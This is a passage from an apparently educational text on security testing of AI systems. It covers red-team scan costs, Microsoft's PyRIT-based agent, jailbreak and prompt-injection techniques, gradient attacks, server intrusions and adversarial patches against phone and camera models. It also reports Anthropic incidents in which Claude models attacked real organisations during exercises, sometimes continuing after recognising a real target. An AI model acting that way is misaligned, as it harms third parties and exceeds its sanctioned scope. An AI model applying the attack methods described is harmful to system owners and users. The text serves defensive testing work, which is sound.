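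Penetration-testing rules mainly protect the provider's machines and its other customers. The model's terms of use apply separately. Thousands of requests for harmful content look like abuse whatever the sender's motive, so it is worth telling the provider about a large scan and running it from an account that no live product depends on.

### What a scan costs

Language model providers usually charge by the token, and charge more for output than input. Suppose a team sends 4,000 prompts and collects five answers to each. If each call uses 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the 20,000 calls use 4 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so this example uses round figures of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

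The evaluator processes each prompt and answer along with its grading instructions. If the instructions take 500 tokens and the prompt and answer take another 500, each answer requires 1,000 input tokens. A short verdict might add 50 output tokens.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 million | 6 million | $68 |
| Evaluator, at the same prices | 20 million | 1 million | $50 |
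| Total | 24 million | 7 million | $118 |

The evaluator's input is five times as large as the target's, so a budget that covers only the target's calls is much too small. The figure for the target is also too low for a real application, which sends its own instructions with every question. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would add 40 million input tokens, or $80.

Conversations cost even more, because the target processes all earlier messages again at each turn. With the same message lengths and without the extra instructions, a ten-turn conversation uses 24,500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Running one such conversation for each of 4,000 goals costs $316 for the target, plus the cost of the attacker model and the evaluator.

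All of this costs little compared with staff time. If two people each label 300 answers to check the evaluator, at a minute per answer, the work takes ten hours in total. At $60 an hour, that costs $600, about five times the price of the basic scan. A company trying to save money on testing will be tempted to skip the labelling first, but without it the success rate could be badly wrong.

### Microsoft's hosted AI Red Teaming Agent

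The agent that Fox used is a hosted service built on PyRIT. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, it supplies four things that PyRIT users otherwise have to choose or build for themselves:

- a curated set of harmful requests for each category of risk
- an attacker model that Microsoft fine-tuned for simulating attacks
- evaluators that score each answer
- a scorecard that breaks down success rates by attack technique and risk category

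The service then applies PyRIT's techniques to the requests. Of the 24 that Microsoft lists, 18 only change how the text is written, for example by reversing it or turning it into Morse code. The rest include jailbreak templates, prompt injection, multi-turn attacks and rewording a request in the past tense. Rewording succeeded more often in Fox's scan of Hermes. Simple text changes succeeded in 2 of 24 attempts, the past tense in 2 of 16, and the past tense combined with an encoding in 3 of 16. These counts are too small to rank the techniques, but they are not evidence that a long list of encodings makes a scan thorough.

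Teams can run the agent on their own computers or in Microsoft's cloud. A local run can attack any application the tester connects, as Fox did with Ollama. Cloud runs can only attack models and agents hosted on Azure and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. They can repeat on a schedule, which would help catch silent updates. When Microsoft launched the agent in April 2025, it billed customers for the evaluators' work, shown in the evaluator's row of the cost table (Microsoft, 2025).

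In November 2025, Microsoft added tests for agents. One test checks for prohibited actions, such as changing a password without approval. The service drafts a list of these actions, and a person must confirm or edit it before the run starts. Another test checks for prompt injection by planting attacks in synthetic e-mails and documents and passing them to the agent through mock tools. A third looks for leaks of sensitive data.

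The leak test's evaluator checks for text in the format of sensitive data, whether the data are real or the model made them up. An agent that invents a bank account number therefore fails, even though it has revealed nothing. Such a failure is a reasonable warning sign, but a planted marker, such as the BLUE-HERON-42 code from the earlier example, would distinguish a real leak from invented data.

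The mock tools can only return synthetic data and don't imitate actions, so a test of a refund agent doesn't show what happens to the money. Microsoft also limits the attacks because it can't yet lock down the test environment completely, so a clean result covers only those limited attacks. The service is still a preview, which Microsoft does not recommend for production workloads. Microsoft also advises customers to review the results before acting on them because the evaluators can produce false positives.

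The default settings make small scans likely. In July 2025, Microsoft set the default at ten attack goals per risk category. If none of the ten succeeds, the share of such goals that would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Trying more encodings of each goal does not lower that limit.

### What the weights allow

A team that runs a model on its own servers can run every test a cloud customer can, and it can also use the model's weights. Most obviously, the weights allow gradient attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient. These tests are realistic if the company uses a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can prepare the attack on their own copy and send the finished text to the company's chatbot. Some of these attacks will fail because the attacker won't know the company's instructions or any extra training it gave the model.

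The weights also let a tester measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To find the chance that the bank's chatbot starts its answer to a prompt $x$ with the secret code $y$, the tester feeds in both and multiplies the probabilities of the code's tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

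This takes one pass through the model. Suppose the result is a probability of 1 in 5,000. A scan that sent the prompt 300 times would miss the leak 94% of the time, while an attacker who sent it 10,000 times would have about an 86% chance of getting the code. The calculation gives only a lower limit on the risk, since the model could also reveal the code later in its answer or spell it backwards. But it puts a figure on the risk even when a scan finds no leak, and few cloud services return enough information for this calculation.

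Tests on an organisation's own servers are also easier to repeat. The tester can fix the model file, software versions, temperature and random seed, and will then usually get the same answers again. Small differences remain possible because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces. If the success rate changes after the team edits the chatbot's instructions, the team can rule out a provider's update as the cause.

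The third gain is that the team can switch off its filters and test the model alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the model alone, and the filter stops 190 of those. The complete system fails on only 1% of attacks, but that rate would rise to 20% if a misconfiguration disabled the filter. A cloud customer who can't turn off the provider's filter can measure only the 1% rate. The ten attacks that got through are the best starting point for an adaptive search, since an attacker would build on those.

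The test has to use the model file that the organisation deploys. Many organisations compress models to fit them on cheaper hardware. In a survey of publicly reachable Ollama servers, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 72% of the formats it observed stored each weight in four bits, against 19% for the usual 16. Compression changes the model slightly, so an attack tuned to the full version may fail on the compressed one, and vice versa. Gradients are easier to compute on the full version, so a tester can search for attacks there and then replay them on the compressed version.

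### What isolation rules out

Organisations often keep a model on their own servers because their data must not leave the premises. The same rule applies to data produced during testing. For example, an answer from a hospital's chatbot may contain a patient's details, and sending it to a commercial language model for scoring would disclose them outside the hospital.

It is easy to overlook that a testing tool can rely on the cloud even when its target is local. Fox's two Ollama models ran outside Azure, but the agent gets its attacker model and evaluators from Azure, so it sent the models' answers there for scoring. This didn't matter in Fox's test because the shop was fictional.

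An isolated team can run a second model on its own hardware to score the system's answers. That model will probably be smaller than the best commercial ones, so staff have to check its scores against a sample of answers they have labelled themselves. Multi-turn attacks also need a local attacker model, and a weak one makes the target seem more secure than it is. The hospital can also fill a test copy of the system with invented patient records. The answers then contain nothing confidential, so the hospital can consider letting an outside model score them, provided that the system's instructions aren't secret either.

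A scanner with no internet connection also goes out of date, because it can't download new attacks. Someone has to bring in updates by hand and record which version each scan used.

### Intrusions through the serving software

An intruder who controls the server doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. The best-documented cases involve Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray accepts jobs over the network without asking for a login. Its developers regard this as a design choice and tell users to run Ray only on a closely controlled network. Security databases list it as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.)

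Attackers began exploiting this weakness in Ray in late 2023. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described the first campaign, ShadowRay, and reported that intruders had compromised thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords and copy data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. Oligo's researchers noticed it in November 2025, but it may have started in September 2024. The attackers submitted their commands as ordinary Ray jobs and used Ray's scheduler to run them on every machine in the cluster. They looked for clusters with expensive graphics processors, and used only about 60% of the processing power so that the owners wouldn't notice. GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the attackers' files on 5 November, but by 10 November the attackers had resumed on GitHub, a similar site.

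Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys for watching attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks. But the intrusions are well supported, because the researchers could read the attackers' commands in the job histories of compromised clusters.

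Ollama has a similar problem with a different cause. It normally answers only requests from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used a different method and found 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. The total of 175,108 may include the same home computer several times if its address changed during the study. The core of 23,000 and the 1,500 that answered are better guides to how many models a stranger could use on a given day.

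SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertise tool calling, and treats this as a sign that they can run code and reach other systems. This probably overstates the danger. A host can advertise the feature because its loaded model can write tool calls, but another program has to carry them out, and a scan from outside doesn't show whether one is connected.

An open Ollama server may also leak secrets directly. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026. With three web requests and no login, an attacker could read parts of the server's memory, including system prompts, access keys and other users' conversations. Ollama had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, released on 25 February. If the bank ran its chatbot on an older version, the code BLUE-HERON-42 could leak this way even if the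 model refused every request for it.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which companies use to run models at scale, had a chain of flaws with the same lesson. In Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the security company explains how an outsider could take over the server without logging in:

1. An oversized request causes an error message that reveals the name of a private area of memory.
2. A feature that lets customers share memory with the server accepts this name without checking who owns the area.
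3. The attacker can now read and change the server's internal data, and from there could gain control of it.

The intruder could then steal the model or alter its answers. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. Wiz's report is evidence of a weakness, but it describes no attacks on real companies. Other researchers found another Triton flaw, which an attacker could exploit without logging in, and demonstrated it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

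Attackers are looking for such servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, though analysts judged that most of this activity was reconnaissance. None of these sources compares intrusions through serving software with attacks on models, so the share of each is unknown. But criminals have already compromised thousands of Ray servers through serving software, and a team that tests only its model leaves that route untested.

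This route also exists on machines in the cloud. About 32% of the Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS identified were at the largest cloud providers. Whoever installs the serving software has to secure it, and on a rented machine that is normally the customer.

### Tools that test the serving software

Prompt scanners such as garak don't test for these flaws. If a company serves its chatbot through Ray, the chatbot answers at one network address and Ray accepts jobs at another. Because garak sends its prompts to the first, it could report a perfect score while an attacker uses the second to mine cryptocurrency.

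Tencent, the Chinese technology company, publishes *AI-Infra-Guard*, an open-source tool for this layer. It takes the network address of a running service, identifies the software and its version from the service's responses, and looks these up in a list of known flaws. It can check a range of addresses in one scan, which helps to find forgotten servers, such as an Ollama server started for a demonstration. In June 2026 the list covered more than 100 programs, including Ollama and Triton, and over 1,600 CVEs. AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard* gives 130 programs and 1,888 rules for the later version 4.5.0. The tool tests for jailbreaks in a separate module, so a team has to run both the scan and that module.

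Checking version numbers against a list of known flaws misses new flaws, and it can wrongly flag an old version that a company has repaired without changing its number. Version numbers also can't show whether a Ray server is safe because, as Lumelsky and Elbaz point out, there is no fixed version to upgrade to. The tester has to check whether Ray accepts a job from a machine that shouldn't be able to send one. Ray's users can verify their configuration with an open-source tool.

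Protect AI, another security company, maintains a free collection called ai-exploits. Some of its modules run in Metasploit and exploit a flaw, which proves the flaw is real and shows how much damage it allows. Its templates for Nuclei, a general vulnerability scanner, only detect the flaw, so they are the better choice on a server that customers are using. Protect AI noted after the first ShadowRay campaign that many professional scanners had no checks for these flaws. Some may have added them since, so a company that already pays for a scanner should ask which AI programs it covers.

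| Weakness | Prompt scanner | AI-Infra-Guard's infrastructure scan | ai-exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals its instructions when a user asks cleverly | Can find it | No | No |
| An old version of the serving software has a published flaw | No | Yes, if the flaw is on its list | Yes, if the collection has a module for it |
| A server accepts jobs from strangers by design | No | Only with a rule for that program | Only with a module for that program |
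| The serving software has a flaw nobody has published | No | No | No |

AI-Infra-Guard is itself a server that needs protection. It has no login, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network. vuln.today's *Ai Infra Guard* lists a flaw in version 4.0 that lets outsiders read details of its scanning tasks. A record of which servers a company scanned and what the scan found would save an intruder a lot of work.

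### Keeping an agent-driven test contained

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents, about one in 23,500, so a short trial of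 the test environment would almost certainly have missed the problem. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed them. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company was still arranging an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

The risk depends on what the tool can decide for itself. garak sends prompts only to the address in its settings. An agent that chooses its own targets and runs commands can reach other systems, and instructions alone won't reliably stop it. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but in four of the six runs the model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. A team that uses such an agent should have the firewall block every address except those of the test systems, and check the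 block before the first run by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Fictional companies should have web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that no real organisation can own them. Someone who can stop the agent should also watch the network log while it runs.

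## Tests of models on phones, cameras and other edge devices

A manufacturer that puts a model on a phone or camera gives every buyer a copy, so it can't rely on a cloud provider's query limits and account blocks. An attacker can buy one device, copy the model file and develop an attack on a workstation with no query limit. HopSkipJump's 25,000 calls per picture are then limited only by computing time, and an attacker with the weights can often use gradients instead. The attack can then work on every device that runs the same model.

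### From one phone to all of them

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) carried out this whole sequence on a real product. SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity. The model runs on the phone, so private pictures don't have to leave it.

The researchers, who work for Skyld AI, searched the service's files on a Pixel 6 for "TFL3", a marker near the start of model files in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for mobile models. They found an unencrypted model that takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. When they fed it explicit pictures, some scores rose above 0.5, from which they worked out how to read the output. They converted the model to PyTorch, a framework that can compute gradients, and used projected gradient descent to alter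 three harmless pictures. Google Messages blurred all three when an Android phone received them.

The same method could let an explicit picture through unblurred, though the researchers chose not to show an example. They claim that an attacker can bypass the filter with any picture, but three examples are not enough to support that. The demonstration shows that an attack created on a workstation can still work after being sent through a real messaging app. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the model, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's phone.

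Encrypting the file would have made the model slower to extract but would not have prevented extraction, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Someone with full control of the phone can intercept the model as it loads.

However, an attacker who has the model can't always choose the input to someone else's device. *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), calls control over the input a strong assumption, because users normally decide what to photograph or type. How much control an attacker has depends on the product. The sender of a message chooses the picture that SafetyCore checks. In an app that examines moles for skin cancer, the patient takes the photograph, and an outsider has no obvious way to alter it. In a banking app that checks faces, the attacker may be the person holding the phone.

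### Counting exposed models in Android apps

Since at least 2019, researchers have measured how easily models can be taken from apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched popular apps from one American and two Chinese app stores for models. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also attacked the models it found. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined how many models attackers could convert into a form that lets them compute gradients.

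| Study | Apps searched | What the researchers found | Unprotected | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 apps with models | 602 apps (41%) | Extracted 18 encrypted models, which 347 apps used |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 | 245 different models in 568 apps | 177 models (72%) | Fooled 116 models (47%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 173,905 | 244 TensorFlow Lite models | Not measured | Converted 226 models (93%) |

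The 41% and 72% figures do not show a trend, because one counts apps and the other counts distinct models. Results also vary by store, from 34% to 76% across the three that Sun and colleagues searched, according to a review of model theft by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024).

Sun and colleagues recognised encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Entropy is almost 8 bits per byte in an encrypted file and usually between 3.5 and 7.5 in an ordinary model file. Their search probably missed some apps. In a check on 438 apps, it missed 30 of the 219 known to contain models, a false negative rate of 13.7%. The paper reports 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps, including the half that had no models.

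Deng and colleagues report that existing attacks worked directly on only 16 of the 245 models, or 6.5%. The rate is low mainly because only 21 models could be attacked without preparation, and the attacks fooled 16 of those. For most of the others, the researchers first had to work out from the app's code how it prepares a picture and what each output means. For example, a model might return "2", and only the app's code specifies that 2 means a red light. After this work, the number of fooled models rose to 116. The researchers counted a model as fooled when one method succeeded on at least 80% of the sample inputs while changing each pixel value by no more than 6% of its range.

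The true share for image models may be higher than 47%, because that figure is calculated from all 245 copies the researchers found. The paper states that they attacked only image models, which made up about 70% of those copies.

One stolen model often exposes many products. The 18 models in Sun and colleagues' study were used in 347 apps, and Nayan and colleagues mention one model shared by more than 80 apps.

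These samples end in 2022, and newer counts are harder to use. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that DeMistify, an automated tool, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps. The same review reports that another project extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps, but that number needs checking because Nayan and colleagues give 16,500 as the number of apps in a 2019 study that extracted 211 models. All these studies looked at phone apps, so their percentages are weak evidence about cameras or cars.

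### What compression does to an attack

Manufacturers often compress a model to fit it on a device. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight as a small whole number. With a scale $s$ and an offset $z$, a weight $w$ becomes

$$w_q = \operatorname{clip}\left(\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{s} + z\right)\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the result within the available range, such as 0 to 255. The approximate weight is then

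$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.437 becomes 44, which stands for 0.44. The error is at most 0.005 unless the weight falls outside the range the integers can represent. Thousands of these errors move the decision boundary slightly, so a picture that barely fooled the full model may not fool the compressed one.

Rounding can also cause gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail. TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients at all. In 2022, Deng and colleagues considered it impossible to convert a TensorFlow Lite model back into one that provides them, because nobody can recover the original weights.

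Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need the original weights. In the example, the device computes with 0.44, so a copy that also uses 0.44 behaves almost identically. Existing conversion programs could convert only 16 of the 244 models they tested. Their tool, REOM, converted 226 by replacing operations that block gradients with equivalent ones that don't. On nine models with suitable test pictures, the conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Guyomard and colleagues later used REOM on SafetyCore.

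An attacker who rebuilds the model from the device may therefore have a better copy for planning attacks than the developers' original, uncompressed file. The developers should test attacks on the rebuilt version too.

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on compression. They took 20 uncompressed models from real apps, made a compressed version of each and ran six gradient-based attacks on both. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2% of its range, the largest change allowed, they succeeded 5–10% less often on the compressed versions. Attacks made on the uncompressed versions also transferred poorly to the compressed ones.

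The researchers conclude that quantisation makes models somewhat more robust, but they also attribute the gap to gradient masking. If masking is the cause, the attacks became weaker without the models becoming safer. The Carlini–Wagner attack lost only 1–2%, which supports this reading because the researchers describe that attack as less dependent on the original model's gradients.

Attacks on rebuilt copies carry over much better. Zhou and colleagues attacked the converted models and replayed the attacks on the originals. For comparison, they also attacked a substitute, a similar public model they had retrained for the same task. The table gives the share of pictures that received any wrong label under projected gradient descent, for four of the nine models.

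| Model's task | Rebuilt copy, change of 0.01 | Rebuilt copy, change of 1.0 | Substitute, change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 89.0% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 100% | 12.4% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the copy did far better than the substitute with a change a hundred times smaller. At that size, the attack hardly worked on the sign language or skin cancer models. With the larger change, the copy beat the substitute by a wide margin on all nine models.

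The paper describes 0.01 as a Euclidean distance over the whole picture, but the units are unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance would allow a change of one step in only about six values, and saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase smaller changes. The researchers may have used another scale or passed unrounded numbers straight to the model. A team repeating the experiment should save each picture and reload it before counting a success.

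Some manufacturers compile the model into program code, which REOM can't convert. This makes the model harder to copy, but *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool for turning such programs back into models.

### Small language models on phones

*FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the model families with versions small enough for a phone. Anyone can download the standard versions, so an attacker doesn't need to extract them from a phone, but a version that a company has trained further on its own data is worth stealing. *FlexServe* warns that an attacker who takes over the phone's operating system can read the weights and the user's data while the model runs. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running the model in a protected part of the processor instead.

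Small models may also be easier to jailbreak. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of balancing a small model's abilities with its safety. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), researchers ran four models on a OnePlus phone, each with roughly half a billion to three billion weights stored in four bits. Jailbreaks still worked on them, and the researchers conclude that running on a phone makes no difference to the risk. Establishing that would require sending the same prompts to the full model on a server and the compressed model on the phone, then comparing the success rates.

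garak can run most of such a test on a workstation, as long as the tester uses the app's own compressed file, instructions and settings. A sample of the successful prompts should then go through the phone itself, because the app may shorten the input or filter the answer.

Prompt injection deserves more of the team's time than jailbreaks, because an owner who jailbreaks an assistant on their own phone mostly affects themselves. *FlexServe* notes that apps feed chat histories and screen contents to on-device models, so a stranger's message can reach the model without the owner typing anything. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights could use Greedy Coordinate Gradient to craft the message. A test should include such a message, with a harmless marker in place of a real instruction.

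### When the attack has to pass through a lens

The image attacks described so far changed a file, but someone standing in front of another person's camera can change only the scene, so the gap between feature space and problem space matters again. Deng and colleagues tested attacks close to this case on two apps. For one that recognises traffic lights for a dashboard camera, they trained a substitute model on 50,000 of the app's outputs, and eight of the ten pictures they made with it fooled the real model. For the other, a face detector, they pasted a small square onto photographs and adjusted it over 5,000 rounds until the detector missed the face in five of the altered pictures. They suggest that criminals could use such attacks on the road or at a face check, but they pasted the square digitally and never printed it.

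Printing makes the task harder. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and the camera sees the patch from different angles and distances and in different light. An attack tuned to one exact picture usually breaks under these changes. The standard answer is to optimise the patch over many random versions of the scene:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log p\left(y^* \mid t(x \oplus \delta)\right)\right]$$

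Here $x \oplus \delta$ is the scene $x$ with the patch $\delta$ pasted in, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. $T$ is a range of transformations, such as turning, shrinking, darkening or blurring the picture, and $t$ is one random draw from it. At each step, the program draws perhaps 30 transformations, averages their gradients and adjusts the patch. Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging to defeat randomised defences.

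Taking the logarithm gives higher scores to patches that work reasonably well everywhere. If one patch gets the wanted label with a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, and another gets it with a probability of 0.6 from both, the logarithms average about −1.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the program scores the second higher.

In the best-known field test, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. This worked in 100% of the photographs taken under laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate trials. The test also used a classifier that receives a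 picture of a sign, whereas a vehicle first has to find the sign in the whole scene and may combine many frames before acting.

### Testing a camera step by step

Suppose a company sells a camera that watches a gate and reports "person", "vehicle" or "nothing". The company wants to know whether someone can make the camera report "nothing" by carrying a printed patch.

The tester should copy the model from a finished camera instead of using the company's original file, because the camera holds the compressed version an attacker would get. The tester also notes the version number of the camera's software.

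To check the copy, the tester sends the same few hundred ordinary photographs to it and to the camera, then compares the scores. Large differences usually mean that the copy prepares photographs differently, for instance by swapping red and blue. Deng and colleagues compared extracted models with the original apps in a similar way, and 98.6% of the models agreed closely.

On the workstation, the tester optimises a patch over random angles, sizes and brightness levels, then pastes it into 200 new photographs of people, all of which the camera classifies correctly without the patch. Suppose the workstation's copy of the model outputs "nothing" for 188 of them, or 94%.

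**Replay on the device.** The tester feeds the same 200 files into the camera just behind its sensor, so they go through all its later processing. If 170 succeed (85%), the nine-point loss comes from differences between the copy and the device. Image compression is a likely cause. In Deng and colleagues' tests on 20 models, JPEG compression and another way of altering pictures reduced attack success by 17% on average. Guyomard and colleagues avoided JPEG files for this reason. If the camera compresses its pictures, the tester should add that step to $T$ and optimise the patch again.

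To repeat the test through the camera, a volunteer holds up the printed patch at three distances, three angles and two light levels, ten times in each of the 18 combinations. The volunteer then runs all 180 trials again with an ordinary picture of the same size, because any large sheet of paper might keep the camera from detecting a person.

| Distance | Patch: camera reports "nothing" | Ordinary picture: camera reports "nothing" |
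|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 54 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| 5 metres | 24 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| 10 metres | 3 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Total | 81 of 180 (45%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |

The patch nearly always works at 2 metres and has no visible effect at 10. These results are more useful than the 45% total, which depends on the distances the tester chose. If the camera hangs 8 metres above the gate, the company has less to worry about, though a larger patch might still work. The volunteer should step away and return between trials, so that the ten trials aren't near-copies of each other.

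### What the tools do and what they leave to people

Software can automate much of the work before the replay. *The overview of Advdroid Tool* lists seven commands for Deng and colleagues' program, which unpack apps, detect and extract models, infer the models' inputs and outputs, and test them. But working research code can be hard to get. Nayan and colleagues list 25 projects for extracting models. Only ten had public code, and the reviewers could reproduce eight. They mark Deng and colleagues' program as not open source.

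| Step | What software automates | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Unpacking Android apps, finding common file formats, reading a decrypted model from memory | A device under the tester's full control, and manual work on unusual encryption or camera software |
| Check the copy | Inferring the inputs and labels of many Android apps, comparing scores | Finding out why the scores differ |
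| Make it attackable | REOM converts most TensorFlow Lite models | A replacement for custom operations, which defeated REOM in 18 of 244 models |
| Attack on the workstation | The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs gradient attacks and can optimise patches over random turns and sizes | The attacker's goal, the limits on the patch and a realistic range of transformations |
| Replay on the device | Counterfit or the Toolbox can send inputs through a predict function | The connection to the device, and someone to restart it when it hangs |
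| Repeat through the lens | A script can count the labels in the camera's log | A printer, stands, lamps, a tape measure and volunteers |

garak and PyRIT have no part in the camera test, because their attacks are for generative models. For a first test of a new camera, the predict function and the bench will probably take longer than the attack itself. Deng and colleagues' program needed under three minutes on average to generate attacks on a model with gradients, and about an hour without them.

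These times also limit how much a software update can help. Guyomard and colleagues note that altered pictures may stop working when the manufacturer changes the model. However, an attacker who has kept the scripts can copy the new version and make new pictures the same day. A camera that never connects to the internet may also run the old model for years. The company should therefore rerun the workstation and replay steps for every release, and repeat the bench tests when the model, the lens or the camera's picture processing changes.

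## What security teams report from using the tools

Much of the public evidence on how security teams use these tools comes from Microsoft, which developed two of them. Reports from practice include details that experiments leave out, such as flaws found in finished products. However, the organisations that publish these reports choose which cases to include, and most sell AI products or AI security.

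### What organisations wanted before Counterfit

Microsoft's figure of 25 out of 28 organisations lacking the right tools comes from a survey that predates Counterfit by 15 months. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organisation. The figure appears in their introduction, but their findings give 22 out of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction seems to add those three to the 22. The percentages are nearly the same, at 89% in the introduction and 88% in the findings.

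The sample is a bigger limitation. It includes no start-ups, most of the organisations are based in the United States or Europe, and ten are cybersecurity companies. All had fairly mature machine-learning projects. Organisations outside this group were probably even less prepared, so the survey may understate the lack of tools.

Demand for tools can be low even where they are lacking. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst thought attacks on models looked futuristic and said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

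Each of the 28 organisations also named the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose evasion. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Counterfit, released later, offered mostly evasion attacks. No organisation chose attacks through software dependencies, yet intruders have since compromised thousands of servers through Ray.

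Ten of the organisations used machine-learning services in the cloud, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models. Relying on the provider leaves the customer's application untested, including any instructions, data and tools the customer has added.

Later surveys report similar results. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a 2026 interview study, cites a survey of 72 practitioners who knew little about security threats to their models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than other kinds. The first finding weakens the second, since people who don't know what an attack on a model looks like will seldom report one.

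### PyRIT in Microsoft's own work

When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it said Counterfit still worked for traditional models but didn't meet its needs for generative ones. It also reported that, in a test of one of its Copilot assistants, its red team picked one category of harm and used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the answers within hours instead of weeks.

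The reported time saving comes from a single exercise, and Microsoft gives no record of the hours or of a comparable manual test. The saving covers only writing prompts and scoring answers, not the time needed to plan the test, check the scores and confirm the findings. The team had not yet measured its scorers' errors, so nobody knows how many of the scores were right.

Microsoft states that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming. The company uses the tool for routine work and to find areas a specialist should examine, but still relies on manual probing to find blind spots. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, agreed in an interview with Help Net Security and thought PyRIT would suit teams that have time to learn a new framework.

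The fullest account of this work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Testing that many products entirely by hand was impractical, so the team used PyRIT to automate part of the work.

The paper gives no total for the flaws found and doesn't separate those found with PyRIT from those found by hand, so it can't show how much the automation contributed. The team that builds PyRIT also chose the five case studies. Two of them show how different the flaws can be.

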